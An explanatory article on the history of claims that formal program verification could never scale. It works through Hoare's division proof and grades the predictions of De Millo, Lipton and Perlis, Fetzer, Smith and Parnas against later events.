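# Past predictions that formal verification could never scale, and how they fared

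## What is formal verification, and what would it mean for it to scale?

Formal verification uses mathematical logic, usually with a computer's help, to prove that a system such as a program, chip or communication protocol meets a written specification. A specification is a precise statement of what the system must do or must never do. For example, a sorting routine must return the items it received, in ascending order, and a railway controller must never clear two trains onto the same stretch of track. A proof covers every run that falls under the specification, while a test checks only one run.

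The idea is nearly as old as the stored-program computer. In June 1949 Alan Turing gave a talk in Cambridge on how to check a large routine. Leroy (2021), in *How can we reason about software?*, presents that talk as the discovery of program proof. Turing compared the job to checking a long addition, which splits into small independent pieces if the column totals are written down, but otherwise has to be checked at one sitting because of the carries. He wanted programmers to write assertions about the state of the machine at chosen points, so that a checker could verify them one by one. In 1969 Tony Hoare's *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* built on Robert Floyd's work with flowcharts and turned such assertions into a formal logic.

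Since the 1970s, respected computer scientists have predicted that proofs of this kind could not work on real systems. A five-line program is enough to show some of what attracts people to the method and some of what its critics attacked.

### A short program and its proof

Hoare's basic unit, now called a Hoare triple, has the form {P} Q {R}. It means that if the statement P is true before the program Q starts, and Q finishes, then the statement R is true afterwards. P is called the precondition and R the postcondition.

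His own example divides x by y through repeated subtraction, leaving the quotient in q and the remainder in r. All variables are non-negative whole numbers.

```
r := x
q := 0
while y ≤ r do
    r := r − y
    q := q + 1
```

The triple to prove is {true} program {r < y and x = r + y × q}. The precondition "true" means that the program may start from any values at all. The postcondition requires a remainder smaller than the divisor, and a quotient and remainder that multiply back to x. For x = 17 and y = 5 the run looks like this:

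| Moment | r | q | r + y × q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the loop | 17 | 0 | 17 |
| After pass 1 | 12 | 1 | 17 |
| After pass 2 | 7 | 2 | 17 |
| After pass 3 | 2 | 3 | 17 |

The last column stays put. The equation x = r + y × q is the loop invariant, a statement that is true when the program reaches the loop and true again after every pass. The table shows this for one pair of inputs. The proof shows it for all of them:

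1. Start. After the first two lines r equals x and q equals 0, so r + y × q is x + y × 0, which is x.
2. One pass. Suppose the invariant holds and the loop test y ≤ r has come out true. The body takes y from r and adds 1 to q. The new total is (r − y) + y × (q + 1), which multiplies out to r + y × q, and that was x. The loop test matters here, because without negative numbers r − y makes sense only when y is no larger than r.
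3. Exit. The loop stops only when its test is false, so r < y. The invariant still holds. Those two facts together are the postcondition.

Hoare's fully formal version has twelve lines, each with its axiom or rule beside it. It works backwards through the assignments. For a statement about q to hold after q := q + 1, the same statement with q + 1 in place of q must hold before. He admitted that the result was "excessively tedious", like all formal proofs. A machine can do the tedious part, which is algebra, but finding the invariant takes invention, whether by a person or a tool.

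If y is 0, the test y ≤ r is always true, subtracting y changes nothing, and the program runs forever. The triple is still true because it covers only runs that finish. Hoare pointed out that his rules gave no basis for proving termination. To prove it here, one requires y > 0 at the start and finds a quantity, such as r, that shrinks on every pass and cannot shrink forever. Turing had already asked for such a quantity in 1949, and the last two of the five checks on a loop in the University of Scranton's *SE 504 Formal Methods and Models* concern it. Computer scientists call the triple's guarantee partial correctness, and they call it total correctness when termination is also proved.

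A less obvious flaw is that the specification doesn't require x and y to keep their original values. A program that sets x, r and q to 0 and y to 1 therefore meets it without dividing anything, because r < y and x = r + y × q are both true when it stops. Hoare had called his condition necessary but not sufficient for correctness. The informal step from what people want to the formal statement they write down is the specification gap, and a proof begins only after that step. Forty years later, in *Retrospective*, Hoare (2009) counted errors in the specification among the things verification cannot protect against.

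### Proof beside testing

If x and y are 32-bit numbers, the division program has 2⁶⁴ possible pairs of inputs, about 18 billion billion. A machine that tried a billion pairs a second would need almost 600 years. The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra (1970) wrote in *Notes on Structured Programming* that testing can be used to show "the presence of bugs, but never to show their ...", and this arithmetic is the reason behind that sentence, the best known on the subject. Taken literally, it is too strong. Trying every input does prove a function correct when there are few enough inputs, as the essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out. With 8-bit numbers, the division program has 65,536 pairs, which a laptop can try almost instantly.

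Tests can also catch problems that a proof misses. Anyone who ran the sham program on 17 and 5 would see a quotient of 0 and know that something was wrong. Hoare noted in 1969 that a proof about a program's text holds for the running program only if the compiler and hardware behave as the axioms assume. By 2009 he thought that his basic mistake had been to treat proof and testing as opposed, and that engineers should use both to accumulate evidence.

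### Ways of getting a proof

The division example uses deductive verification, in which a person, a tool or both build a proof about the program from logical rules. Today, the programmer usually writes the specification and the invariants, and a tool works out which formulas must then be true and tries to prove them.

A proof assistant is a program that lets people write proofs and mechanically checks every step. Every accepted step must pass through a small part of its code, called the trusted kernel, so users need to trust only that part. A bug elsewhere may waste a user's time, but it cannot make the program accept a false theorem.

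In model checking, the user supplies a finite model of the system and a property it should satisfy, instead of writing a proof. The tool explores every state the model can reach, and if a run breaks the property, the tool returns that run. Two traffic lights with three colours each have nine combined states, and a model checker can search all nine for one where both lights are green. Ten such lights have 59,049 combined states. This exponential growth in the number of states as components are added is called the state explosion.

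A SAT solver determines whether a logical formula can be made true by assigning true or false to each of its variables. For example, "a or b", "not a or b", and "not b" cannot all be true together. The third requires b to be false, so the first requires a to be true, which makes the second false. Verification engineers write "some input makes this circuit violate its specification" as one very large formula and give it to a solver. Any assignment that makes the formula true gives an input that exposes a bug. If the solver proves that no such assignment exists, the circuit meets the specification.

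### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Two bodies of theory seem to rule all this out. The first is undecidability. In 1936 Turing proved that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to determine, for every program and input, whether the program will halt. Rice's theorem, from Henry Gordon Rice's 1951 dissertation, extends the result to every property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack. Meeting a specification is normally such a property, so no verifier can handle every program without help and always give a correct answer.

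The theorem means that each proposed tool fails on at least one program. It does not show that any particular program is beyond proof, and the division loop can be proved correct. *What does "Undecidable" mean, anyway* explains that showing a problem is decidable takes one program that solves it, while showing that it is undecidable means ruling out all possible programs. The theorem no longer applies if a tool builder gives up any one of the demands. The tool may ask a person for the invariant, accept only a restricted class of systems (finite ones, for model checking), or sometimes answer "unknown".

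Byron Cook's team at Microsoft Research took the last approach with Terminator, a tool that tries to prove that Windows device drivers will finish what they are doing. Cook thought Turing's theorem had scared people off. Most working programs stop for simple reasons, because their programmers had simple reasons in mind, and by 2011 tools of this type could handle simple systems code of up to about 30,000 lines. But nobody could yet prove that one notorious loop stops for every starting number. The loop halves a number if it is even, and triples it and adds one if it is odd, until it reaches 1.

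Worst-case hardness is a milder obstacle. Some method always gives an answer, but no method can be fast on every input, or none is believed possible. The standard example is SAT, which Stephen Cook proved NP-complete in 1971. This means that a fast method for all SAT formulas would give fast methods for a huge family of other problems (P would equal NP), and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Cook's proof concerns the worst formulas and does not establish whether the ones engineers write are hard.

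Those turned out to be far easier than the theory had led people to fear. Vardi (2014), in *Boolean Satisfiability*, reported that solvers routinely handled industrial formulas with millions of variables, although theorists had shown that the same algorithms must take exponential time on certain families. Richard Lipton, who had co-written a famous attack on program proofs in 1979, heard researchers at a workshop say that their solvers easily handled every SAT instance that arises naturally. Lipton (2009), in *SAT Solvers*, asked why this was true and whether P equals NP after all. Five years later, Vardi still had no answer, and nobody understood why the solvers' rules of thumb worked so well or why they did badly in some areas. This is a problem for optimists too, because they have no theoretical guarantee that solvers will do as well on the next kind of problem.

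### Four senses of "scale"

When critics said that verification would not scale, they could have meant several things.

One measure of scale is the size of the system, in lines of code or number of states. Dijkstra, who supported proving programs correct, worried about size. According to the blogger egdaylight's summary, he thought that a mathematical technique that works on a small demonstration program may not work on one a thousand times larger, and that people are too ready to treat such differences as gradual.

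Another is the degree of automation, meaning how much the machine does alone, and in particular whether it can find the invariants. Automation has improved greatly. Hoare estimated in 2009 that the algorithms for finding proofs and counterexamples had become at least a thousand times more efficient since 1969. He multiplied that by the gains in hardware to get a rough figure of a trillion-fold improvement.

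Verification also takes labour, which is measured in person-years or as a proof-to-code ratio, the number of lines of proof written for each line of verified code. Hoare's proof of a five-line division program took twelve lines, a ratio of 2.4, and its invariant was very easy.

The fourth sense is breadth of use: how many of the people who build software or chips verify anything at all.

Verification can scale in one of these senses without scaling in the others. A team may prove a large system correct by hand but take many years, succeeding on size and failing on cost. A tool may check millions of lines of code without human help but rule out only division by zero, which is a small part of correctness. A method can also work well at an acceptable price and find almost no users, because software developers' customers put up with bugs. A prediction may therefore fail in one sense of "scale"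 and hold in another, so a critic and an advocate can both feel vindicated by the same project.

### Grading a prediction

To grade a prediction fairly, we need its exact wording, including scope words such as "any", "never" and "in practice". We also need its date and whether it concerned proofs of full correctness or of a single property. Then we have to decide what evidence would count for or against it.

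Whether a prediction failed depends largely on the words that set its scope. "Nobody will ever prove a program of 10,000 lines correct" is refuted by a single such proof, however much effort it took. "Programmers will not, in practice, prove their programs" can still be true after a hundred such proofs, as long as nearly all other programmers work without them. A critic who made the second prediction should not be judged as if they had made the first.

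| Grade | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Failed | A clear case contradicts the claim as its author worded it |
| Held | Events agree with the claim up to its deadline or, if it has none, up to October 2026 |
| Partly held | The claim has separable parts, or covers several senses of "scale", and these came out differently |
| Undecided | The wording is too loose to test, or the evidence is missing |

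We grade each prediction on whether it came true, not on the argument for it. A critic can reason well about the proofs of the time and still be wrong about what later tools would do, or be right about the outcome for a reason that turned out to be irrelevant.

Predictions without a deadline are easier to defend. A claim that something will never happen can hold only provisionally, and Hoare's 1969 forecast that program proving would "eventually" be worthwhile can hardly fail. The same cut-off, October 2026, applies to both kinds of prediction. A "never" has held so far if nothing has contradicted it by then, while an "eventually" that has not yet come true is still undecided.

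## What did the 1979 critique of program proofs predict?

The best-known attack on program proofs is *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, by Richard De Millo of Georgia Tech and Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis of Yale. They presented it at a programming-languages conference in January 1977, then published a longer and gloomier version under the same title in the May 1979 issue of *Communications of the ACM*, the flagship magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM).

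John McCarthy, the inventor of the programming language Lisp and an advocate of program verification, thought it "a continuing disgrace to anyone who thinks mathematically" that people still debugged programs. In *Expanding the Role of Verification in Computer Science Education*, McCarthy (1978) wanted programmers to prove that a program meets its specification, and a computer to check the proof and write as much of it as possible.

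### How mathematicians come to believe a theorem

Researchers in verification hoped to give programs the certainty of mathematics, so De Millo and colleagues began by asking how mathematicians become certain, and thought formal logic had little to do with it. Bertrand Russell had shown in *Principia Mathematica* that ordinary proofs can be reduced to formal steps, but after three volumes he had barely got past elementary arithmetic.

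Publication does little to establish that a theorem is correct either. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam estimated that his colleagues publish 200,000 theorems a year, most of which other mathematicians ignore. Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof that four colours are enough for any map was accepted for eleven years before Percy Heawood found the flaw. In a case from the critics' own time, an American and a Japanese group announced contradictory results about the same topological object. They exchanged proofs, and neither group could find a mistake in the other's. A third group then reached the American answer with a different proof, and the Japanese group went back to reconsider their result.

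The critics argued that mathematicians come to believe a proof through a social process. A mathematician explains the proof to colleagues, circulates a draft and sends it to referees. If it interests people, they restate it in their own terms, generalise it, use it in other proofs and connect it to other fields. When Paul Cohen introduced a method called forcing into set theory in the 1960s, hardly anybody understood his proof. Others recast it in algebraic terms, and by 1976 graduate students were learning it as routine. Mathematicians can put only a few theorems a year through this process, and they choose ones that are simple to state and pleasant to think about.

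### Why nobody would believe a verification

The critics argued that proofs about programs never enter the process by which mathematicians read, restate and reuse each other's proofs. Program proofs are long because real specifications are full of special cases. The payroll of the French National Railroad, for example, needed more than 3,000 pay rates, including separate rates for going uphill and downhill. The proofs are also shallow. Most of a verification is substitution and simple algebra repeated thousands of times, and even a tiny program could need dozens of pages. People read a hard proof for its ideas, and a verification contains none. If nobody reads it, nobody can restate, generalise or reuse it, so a user must either believe it blindly or not believe it at all.

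The critics also pointed to the gap between what people want a program to do and its formal specification. They added that a program's agreement with its specification means little unless people wrote the two independently. In practice, they argued, when a program fails, programmers consult the specification to change the program, or change the specification in response to the failure.

Some advocates conceded that most programs would go unverified but still wanted to verify the software for air-traffic control, missiles and spacecraft, where they thought the risks would justify any expense. De Millo and colleagues answered that this was impossible however high the stakes, because nobody could force himself to read the proofs of such systems.

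Other advocates hoped that a machine would produce the proofs. The critics cited results on the length of formal proofs, which implied that a computer able to decide the truth of every formula of up to a thousand bits in one simple mathematical theory would have to fill the observable universe, even if its parts were the size of a proton. The critics also cited Ralph London, who favoured verification but doubted that anyone could build an "out-to-lunch" system, one that could produce proofs unattended.

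"Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs" also considers the case where someone does build an automatic verifier. A programmer submits a 300-line input/output package and returns several hours later to find a 20,000-line verification and the message "VERIFIED". He now knows that the package meets its specification, but not within what limits it will work or what it will do beyond them.

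The critics thought this could do real harm. Designers who feel sure that a structure is right tend to remove the safeguards they added while they were unsure, so when it does fail, it fails massively. The critics called this the Titanic effect. Their example was Euclid, a programming language designed for verification. Its designers expected people to verify every Euclid program, so they made no special provision for errors at run time.

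The critics thought that a programmer would get the message "NOT VERIFIED", make a change, run the verifier again and get the same message, because any sufficiently large human artifact is imperfect.

The critics found only one defence of verification attractive, the argument that it could scale up. Researchers would first prove small algorithms correct, whose proofs people do read, and then build large systems and their proofs from the verified parts. The critics accepted the plan for algorithms but denied that anyone builds real systems out of them. Babysitting one sleeping child for an hour, they wrote, does not scale up to raising a family of ten. They repeated an estimate that more than half the code in a production system is user interfaces and error messages, and they noted that changing a single bit can wreck a program.

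### The predictions one by one

Several separate forecasts run through this argument, and they need different evidence.

| Prediction | The critics' words | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can verify a real system | Impossible for "any system large enough and flexible enough to do any real-world task" | One verified system that people use for real work |
| No verifier will manage without human help | "fully automated verifying systems are out of the question" | A tool that reliably proves real programs correct by itself |
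| A verifier will never pass a real program | "The message will never read 'VERIFIED.'" | One real program that passes |
| Large proofs will not be sums of small ones | No reason to think "a big verification can be the sum of many small verifications" | A large proof assembled from separate proofs of the parts |
| A proof will not carry over to a changed program | "not even to a program only one single line different from the original" | Teams that update a proof for much less than it first cost |
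| No community will form around verifications | "No community could develop." | People who read, reuse and extend one another's verifications |
| Real specifications will be huge and unstable | "frequently of the same order of magnitude as the systems themselves" | Real systems with short specifications that last |
| Programs made tidy for the sake of verification will fail worse | "particularly susceptible to the Titanic effect" | A record of failures no worse than those of other programs |

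None of these predictions has a deadline. The claims about sums of proofs and changed programs are strictly about the evidence in 1979, because the critics wrote that there was "no reason to believe" otherwise. But the critics concluded from these claims that discontinuity "sounds the death knell for verification", which is a forecast, so it is fair to grade the claims as forecasts too.

The 1979 text's examples of real-world software are systems that write bills, schedule events and issue tickets. These examples make it harder for a critic to dismiss any verified program as a toy. De Millo and colleagues also counted compilers and operating systems among the programs whose specifications fill volumes, so a verified compiler or operating system in daily use would be a fair test.

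"Verify" is harder to define. If it means producing a complete proof, a single example refutes the prediction. But the critics also wrote that verifications are "worthless" unless people can read, understand and refine them. On that reading, a proof that only a machine has checked does not count, whatever the size of the program. The prediction is then about belief, and the critics made it explicitly when they wrote that they could not see how verification would affect anyone's confidence in programs. Testing it requires finding out whether informed people trust verified software more, and whether they have good grounds to.

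DeMillo and colleagues became more pessimistic between the 1977 and 1979 versions. The 1977 version already included the 300-line package and called total automation out of the question, but it didn't include the Titanic effect, the endless "NOT VERIFIED" or the argument from discontinuity. They ended it by suggesting that proofs combined with engineering techniques "may yet succeed", for instance if programmers build and study general structures that many programs can share. In 1979 they still recommended general structures, but as a way to make software reliable instead of verifiable. They acknowledged that they might be "proved wholly wrong", and asked colleagues not to make verification the only avenue of research.

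### What researchers had verified by 1979

De Millo and colleagues wrote that the field had not yet verified a single working system. They said the largest tasks it could handle were algorithms like FIND, Hoare's method for picking out an item by rank, such as the tenth-smallest number in a list, and model programs like GCD, which finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers. A proof of a program in Cobol, the standard business language, that printed real cheques would have impressed them.

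Susan Gerhart, a verification researcher at the University of Southern California, gave a similar assessment. In *Program Verification in the 1980s*, Gerhart (1978) listed "more than one large-scale demonstration" among the breakthroughs the field still needed. She expected that before 1980 someone would prove the correctness of programs of a few hundred lines from real applications, at considerable expense. She thought proofs that started from scratch, as nearly all did, would be prohibitively expensive, and compared the work to reading the first chapter of a mathematics book and then trying the hard exercises at the end. Even optimists thought full mastery of human-guided theorem provers was ten years away, and provers that could find proofs by themselves were thirty years away.

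There may have been exceptions. In 1967 McCarthy and James Painter had proved a simple compiler correct, though it was a demonstration and not a production tool. W. D. Maurer of George Washington University, in a letter in *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs* (1979), cited his own 1976 paper on proving a flight-director program for an airborne minicomputer. He did not give the program's size or say that any aircraft had used it, and the critics did not address it in their reply. They were close to right about the state of the art, and the dispute was over whether it would last.

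### The replies, and how well they held up

Dijkstra answered the 1977 version of the critique in EWD638, *A political pamphlet from the Middle Ages*. He objected to the arithmetic of the thought experiment, about 66 lines of proof for each line of program, and called the picture a complete caricature. He was right that the critics had no measurements to support their ratio, but nobody had yet proved a program large enough to provide any. His own alternative, that a good mathematician looks for theorems with concise proofs, was based on his experience with programs that suited that approach.

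Dijkstra also wrote that "we all know of cases" in which a proof had dramatically increased confidence in a particular piece of software, but he named none. The critics replied that they would not concede this had ever happened with real software, and Yodaiken (2008) quotes their reply with approval in *dijkstra versus perlis*. Both sides were reporting impressions. Dijkstra had better grounds for saying that proofs were discussed, since researchers were busy sharing their experience of how to prove programs. But the critics had accepted that people read proofs of small algorithms, and discussion of methods doesn't show that anyone would read the proof of a billing system.

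In November 1979, the ACM published ten pages of letters about that year's version of the paper. Nine of the eleven correspondents were broadly sympathetic, and several of them worked in industry. Richard Hill of A.C. Nielsen, who had worked on numerical software for ten years, could not recall one case in which a proof would have been useful. He wrote that he would rather have a program with two bugs now than a perfect one next year.

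Hill also presented data from a survey of 69 data-processing organisations, in which maintenance and enhancement took 48 percent of staff hours. Enhancements for users accounted for 40 percent of that time, and emergency fixes and routine debugging for only 17 percent. This was the best evidence anyone in the exchange offered that real specifications keep changing.

Some correspondents went further than the critics. Harvey Abramson of the University of British Columbia suspected that no major program in Euclid would "ever be verified by man, woman, child, beast, or machine". Joshua Turner of the insurer Penn Mutual Life expected the automatic verifier to become a historical curiosity.

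Leslie Lamport's *Letter to the Editor* (1979) looks like a rebuttal, but he meant it as a plea to change the ACM's rules for publishing algorithms. Those rules, which had also appeared in the May issue, covered indentation and comments but didn't ask for an argument that the program was correct. Lamport wanted authors to convince readers of correctness "just as mathematicians must", which means with informal proofs. In a later note on the letter, he complained that nobody had understood its purpose. He thought that the critics had made some excellent observations, but that a few red herrings had led them to wrong conclusions about verification. He also thought they had picked only the most naive advocates as opponents, though he admitted that there were quite a few of those.

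Maurer wrote the only detailed rebuttal, in seventeen numbered points. To the claim that anybody who ran into the hall with a verification would become a social pariah, he answered with a story. A colleague could not see why an eleven-line program that sorts 100 numbers must stop. The program compares neighbours, swaps them if they are in the wrong order and then usually steps back, so its position I wanders up and down the list. Maurer was about a mile down the interstate when he saw the answer, and he rushed back to tell his colleague. Let U be the number of pairs, neighbours or not, that are out of order. Then the quantity 2U − I + 99 is a whole number, is never negative inside the loop, and gets smaller on every pass:

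| What happens in one pass | Change in U | Change in I | Change in 2U − I + 99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No swap, step forward | 0 | +1 | −1 |
| Swap at the first position, step forward | −1 | +1 | −3 |
| Swap anywhere else, step back | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The critics replied that the story supported them, and on this point they had the stronger argument. Maurer had kept thinking about the problem because the program was short, clean and interesting, and they doubted that he would do the same for a report-writing routine in a Cobol accounting package.

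Maurer's arguments about large programs and changed programs were stronger. He wrote that a main program calling n subroutines needs n + 1 proofs, because the proof of the main program can rely on what is already proved about each subroutine. He acknowledged trouble with some ways of passing data between routines, but not with the simplest and most common ones. Because a careless change to a program can cause havoc, the critics had inferred that a proof cannot survive even a careful change.

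The division program supports his view. Suppose a programmer adds a line at the top that reports an error and stops if y is 0, and the specification is changed to allow this. All three steps of the old proof still apply word for word to the rest of the program. Now suppose instead that a programmer mistakenly changes the loop test from y ≤ r to y < r. For x = 10 and y = 5, the program then stops with a remainder of 5. The invariant still holds, but the proof fails at the exit step, where the mistake takes effect. So there was some reason to believe that proofs carry over, and the critics' wording was too strong even in 1979.

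It was unclear whether the saving would hold for large programs. Gerhart's 1978 list of open problems included how much of a proof stays valid after a modification, and she knew of only one piece of work on it.

The two sides hardly differed on automation. Maurer agreed that fully automatic verifiers were out of the question for all but the simplest classes of program, but said that a verifier could be useful without being fully automatic. For real machine-language programs, the user normally had to supply information at least as long as the program itself. He offered to prove a two-page cheque-writing program for about $10,000, and admitted that this was not cost-effective. Program correctness, he wrote, had gone from impossible to "merely hideously expensive". His account contradicts the critics' word "impossibility" but confirms much of what they had said about resources.

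De Millo, Lipton and Perlis ended their answer by demanding evidence that an imperfect or unfinished proof raises confidence or helps to find errors as well as ordinary testing does. So far, they wrote, there were only testimonials from people who did verification. Neither Dijkstra nor Maurer had offered such a comparison, and Gerhart had already said that the field lacked experimental methods for validating its claims.

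### Which parts of the argument can fall alone

Asperti, Geuvers and Natarajan (2009), in *Social processes, program verification and all that*, observed that the 1979 critique rests mostly on an analogy with proofs in mathematics. The analogy assumes that people can come to trust a proof only by reading and discussing it.

Maurer disputed the critics' argument by comparing proof checkers to compilers. Programmers trust a compiler without reading the machine code it produces. If people came to trust a proof checker in the same way, verifications could be worth having even if they were as long and dull as the critics feared, and even if the critics were right about how mathematicians work. The University of Edinburgh's teaching notes on the paper, *Feedback on De Millo et al Paper*, suggest that full formal proof may always have been the ideal, and that mathematicians settled for social checking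 because long formal proofs were out of reach without a computer.

The prediction about automation doesn't depend on any of this. It can hold even if people verify real systems by guiding the tools, which takes labour. The critics' support for it was weaker than it looks, because their example of a universe-sized computer illustrates worst-case hardness. As Maurer pointed out, a worst-case result does not make it futile to prove a particular program correct.

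The claims about combining proofs, changed programs and community are more closely connected. The critics argued that people would read someone else's verification only if they hoped to borrow something from it, and that there is nothing to borrow if no proof helps with any other. If proofs can be combined and reused, people have a reason to share them. A community might still fail to form because even a reusable proof can be tedious, but that would be a different reason.

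The critique's claims about specifications would hold even if verifiers were perfect. If nobody can state what a payroll program should do, or if the answer changes next week, there is nothing stable to prove. In *discussion about proving again*, Lipton (2022) gave the complexity of real systems as the first of the argument's two parts, and called the correctness of such systems "very case based". This objection does not apply to a system with a short, settled specification, so it limits where verification is worth trying but does not show that verification must fail. Maurer conceded that proof cannot establish what users want, and expected most of the bugs in a verified program to result from this limitation.

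The Titanic effect is a different kind of prediction because it applies only if verifiers sometimes succeed. Nobody can find out how verified programs fail until a real program has been verified, and by then the critics will have been wrong that this would never happen.

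## What other arguments said that verification must fail?

In September 1988, *Communications of the ACM*, which had printed the 1979 critique, published another attack on program proofs, "Program Verification: The Very Idea", by James Fetzer, a philosopher at the University of Minnesota in Duluth. Fetzer argued that verifiers had misunderstood what a program is, and he mostly set aside the question of how people come to believe a proof. Other critics based their arguments on the messiness of the world, the size of military software, the halting problem and the compiler. Some of these arguments include predictions that can be checked against later events, while others would stay true whatever verifiers achieved.

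### Abstract programs and physical machines

Fetzer distinguished algorithms from programs. An algorithm is a logical structure, so people can prove things about it as they do about triangles. A program, in his sense, sits in the memory of a physical computer and causes that computer to act. Its effects depend on chips and wires, which people can learn about only by observation, and observation never gives certainty. Fetzer concluded that it is "not even a theoretical possibility" for verification to become a general and "completely reliable method for guaranteeing program performance".

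For example, a faulty memory chip might change the variable r while Hoare's division program is running. The answer is then wrong, but the proof is still valid, because its axioms describe a machine whose memory keeps whatever the program stores there.

Ten researchers called Fetzer's article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous" in a joint letter, *Editorial Process Verification* (Ardis, Basili, Gerhart and colleagues, 1989), and accused the editors of failing the public by printing it. They said Fetzer was attacking a straw man, because nobody in the field claimed an absolute guarantee about hardware. They also complained that he cited almost none of the technical literature and seemed unaware that people had applied formal methods to compilers, operating systems and hardware. If his argument made verification useless, they added, it would also make most of theoretical computer science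 useless.

Fetzer called the signatories "The Gang of Ten". He conceded only that one of his sentences, about assembly-language programs, might be literally false. He wrote that he was attacking Hoare's account of verification, so his target was a straw man only if Hoare's position was one. The editor in chief, Peter Denning, defended the decision to publish, saying that four well-known computer scientists had reviewed the article and that it had gone through four rounds of revision.

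There is some evidence that Fetzer was not attacking a straw man, since advocates of verification sometimes talked as he said they did, though they also wrote down the exceptions. In October 1986, *Mathematical checking of programs (quoting Tony Hoare)*, posted by henry to an internet forum on computer risks, quoted Hoare's statement that proof is "technically, a completely reliable method of ensuring the correctness of programs". McCarthy (1989), in *The Very Idea of Program Verification*, a draft reply to Fetzer, gave the goal of the field as eliminating the testing of programs on individual cases. But Hoare had stated in 1969 that his proofs depended on the compiler and the hardware. McCarthy's draft also lists five ways in which a verified program can still go wrong: the machine may fail, its manual may misdescribe it, the compiler or the proof checker may contain errors, and the specification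 may not express what the customer wanted.

McCarthy acknowledged that hardware sometimes fails, but replied that people would be much better off if hardware failure were the usual reason programs didn't meet their specifications.

In *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer* (2025), Lawrence Paulson, the Cambridge computer scientist who created the proof assistant Isabelle, compared verification with physics. He pointed out that Newton proved theorems about a mathematical model of the planets. No theorem can guarantee that the planets will continue to match the model, but it was accurate enough to land people on the moon. Paulson thought Fetzer's argument worked only against people who wanted verification to replace testing entirely. The developers of seL4, an operating-system kernel with a proof of correctness, still test the assumptions behind the proof, the kernel's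 speed and whether its interface is what they intended.

Testing cannot supply the certainty Fetzer had in mind either. After driving a car for an hour, a driver can guess how it will climb a hill. Paulson wrote that software is more like a car that drives beautifully but might explode if exactly 26 leaves blow underneath it.

In *Fetzer* (2019), Peter Ladkin, a computer scientist at the University of Bielefeld, tried to refute Fetzer with a specification that is logically equivalent to "true". Every program meets it, including one running on real hardware, and the proof takes a single step. When Ladkin offered a similar counterexample some years earlier, Patrick Graydon objected that nobody cares about a proof that a program "might do nothing or anything at all" (Ladkin, 2014, *Scalability of Formal Methods*). Graydon was right that such a proof is uninteresting. The example refutes the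 sweeping statement that nobody can prove anything about a running program, but Fetzer's published claim was about a general method for guaranteeing performance, and this specification doesn't guarantee any particular behavior.

Fetzer's argument applies to a five-line program as much as to an operating system, so it does not concern scale. He could repeat it unchanged even if every program had a proof. In a later newsgroup exchange, Fetzer wrote that he had always accepted that verification could exist as a "branch of applied mathematics", which is almost the same phrase McCarthy used to describe verification.

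Some readers still took the article as a forecast. In a 1990 newsgroup discussion, Dave Decot complained that theorem provers were too slow and expensive, which is a claim somebody could check. A poster called Flame Bait replied that program provers did not exist at any price, doubted that anyone could write one, and cited Fetzer's article, which doesn't support that view.

Fetzer's claim gets the grade Held because no proof has ever made a machine immune to physical failure. But no advance in verification could have changed that grade, so we can't infer from the claim how far verification would spread.

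### Models that leave something out

In 1960 the American Ballistic Missile Early Warning System mistook the rising moon for a massive missile attack. With failures like this in mind, the philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith argued in *The limits of correctness* (1985) that people should not feel safer even if all such systems were proven correct.

Smith argued that designers of a computer system first form a model of the problem and then write a program in terms of that model. A proof can show that the program meets a specification written in the same terms, but not that the model matches the world. Smith said that "we have no theory" of the relationship between the model and the world. Every model also omits details, because people could not reason about a complicated situation otherwise.

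Suppose the designers of a warning system specify that it must raise the alarm whenever strong radar echoes arrive from beyond the horizon, but forget that the moon also reflects radar. A program that meets this specification will raise a false alarm at moonrise, and it can still be proved correct because the specification requires that alarm. This is the specification gap again, with the added difficulty that designers who know exactly what they want can still leave out a fact that matters.

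Ladkin (1996), in *Limiting Program Verification*, accepted that a proof does not ensure that a program does what people intend, and said that almost everybody in software engineering accepted this too. He disputed how far the problem extends. A system that controls a patient's drugs needs a model of the patient's body, which may be wrong, but the specification of a chip that does arithmetic doesn't depend on a rough model of the world. For systems that people operate, Ladkin proposed conditional specifications, which might state how an aircraft behaves if the crew follow their procedures. Logic can't determine whether the crew will follow them. He noted that parts of the Airbus A320 flight crew manual already had formal specifications.

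McCarthy's 1989 draft illustrates the same division with an airport program that receives requests to land, puts the aircraft in order and clears each one when the runway is free. One specification relates the program's inputs to the instructions it gives, and whether the program meets it is a purely mathematical question. Another requires that the aircraft land safely. Proving that requires assumptions about sensors, radio links, pilots and aircraft that are not using the system. McCarthy called the first specification "illocutionary" and the second "perlocutionary", borrowing from philosophers who distinguish commanding someone to do something from getting them to do it. He thought that verifiers would often want both, with a theory of the world to link them. Smith's objection applies to that theory and doesn't affect the logic that connects the program with its instructions.

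Smith's claim that a proven program may not do what its users intend has held up. His answer about sleeping at night if those systems were proved correct is Undecided, since nobody has proved them all correct. Ladkin said he would certainly sleep better, but he considered the idea a pipe dream. Smith also warned that the methods of 1985 worked only on simple programs and might not scale up, but "might" is too vague to grade. Ladkin thought it best to remain agnostic about scale, because he knew of no good argument that future provers could never handle very large systems.

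### Software for a missile shield

In March 1983 President Reagan asked American scientists to make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". The Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) that followed would need software to detect an attack, tell warheads from decoys and direct weapons at the warheads. David Parnas, who had spent more than eight years working on software for military aircraft, resigned from SDI's advisory panel on computing on 28 June 1985. He sent eight short essays with his resignation letter, which were published together as *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985). Scientific American's *The Development of Software for Ballistic-Missile Defense* (December 1985) raised similar doubts, warning that reliable software for such a defence might be impossible.

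Parnas pointed out that nobody could test the system under realistic conditions before a war, and that programmers would have no chance to repair it during one. No large software system had ever gone into service without realistic testing. Mathematical proof was an obvious alternative, but in one of the eight essays he explained why he thought it would fail too.

Unlike Fetzer, Parnas accepted that programs are mathematical objects and that people can prove them correct. His objections were about the gap between what verifiers could do in 1985 and what missile defence would need. Better tools could remove some of the obstacles he described, but not others.

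| What Parnas saw in 1985 | What missile defence needed | Could better tools help? |
|---|---|---|
| Proofs of programs well under 500 lines | Software several orders of magnitude larger | Yes |
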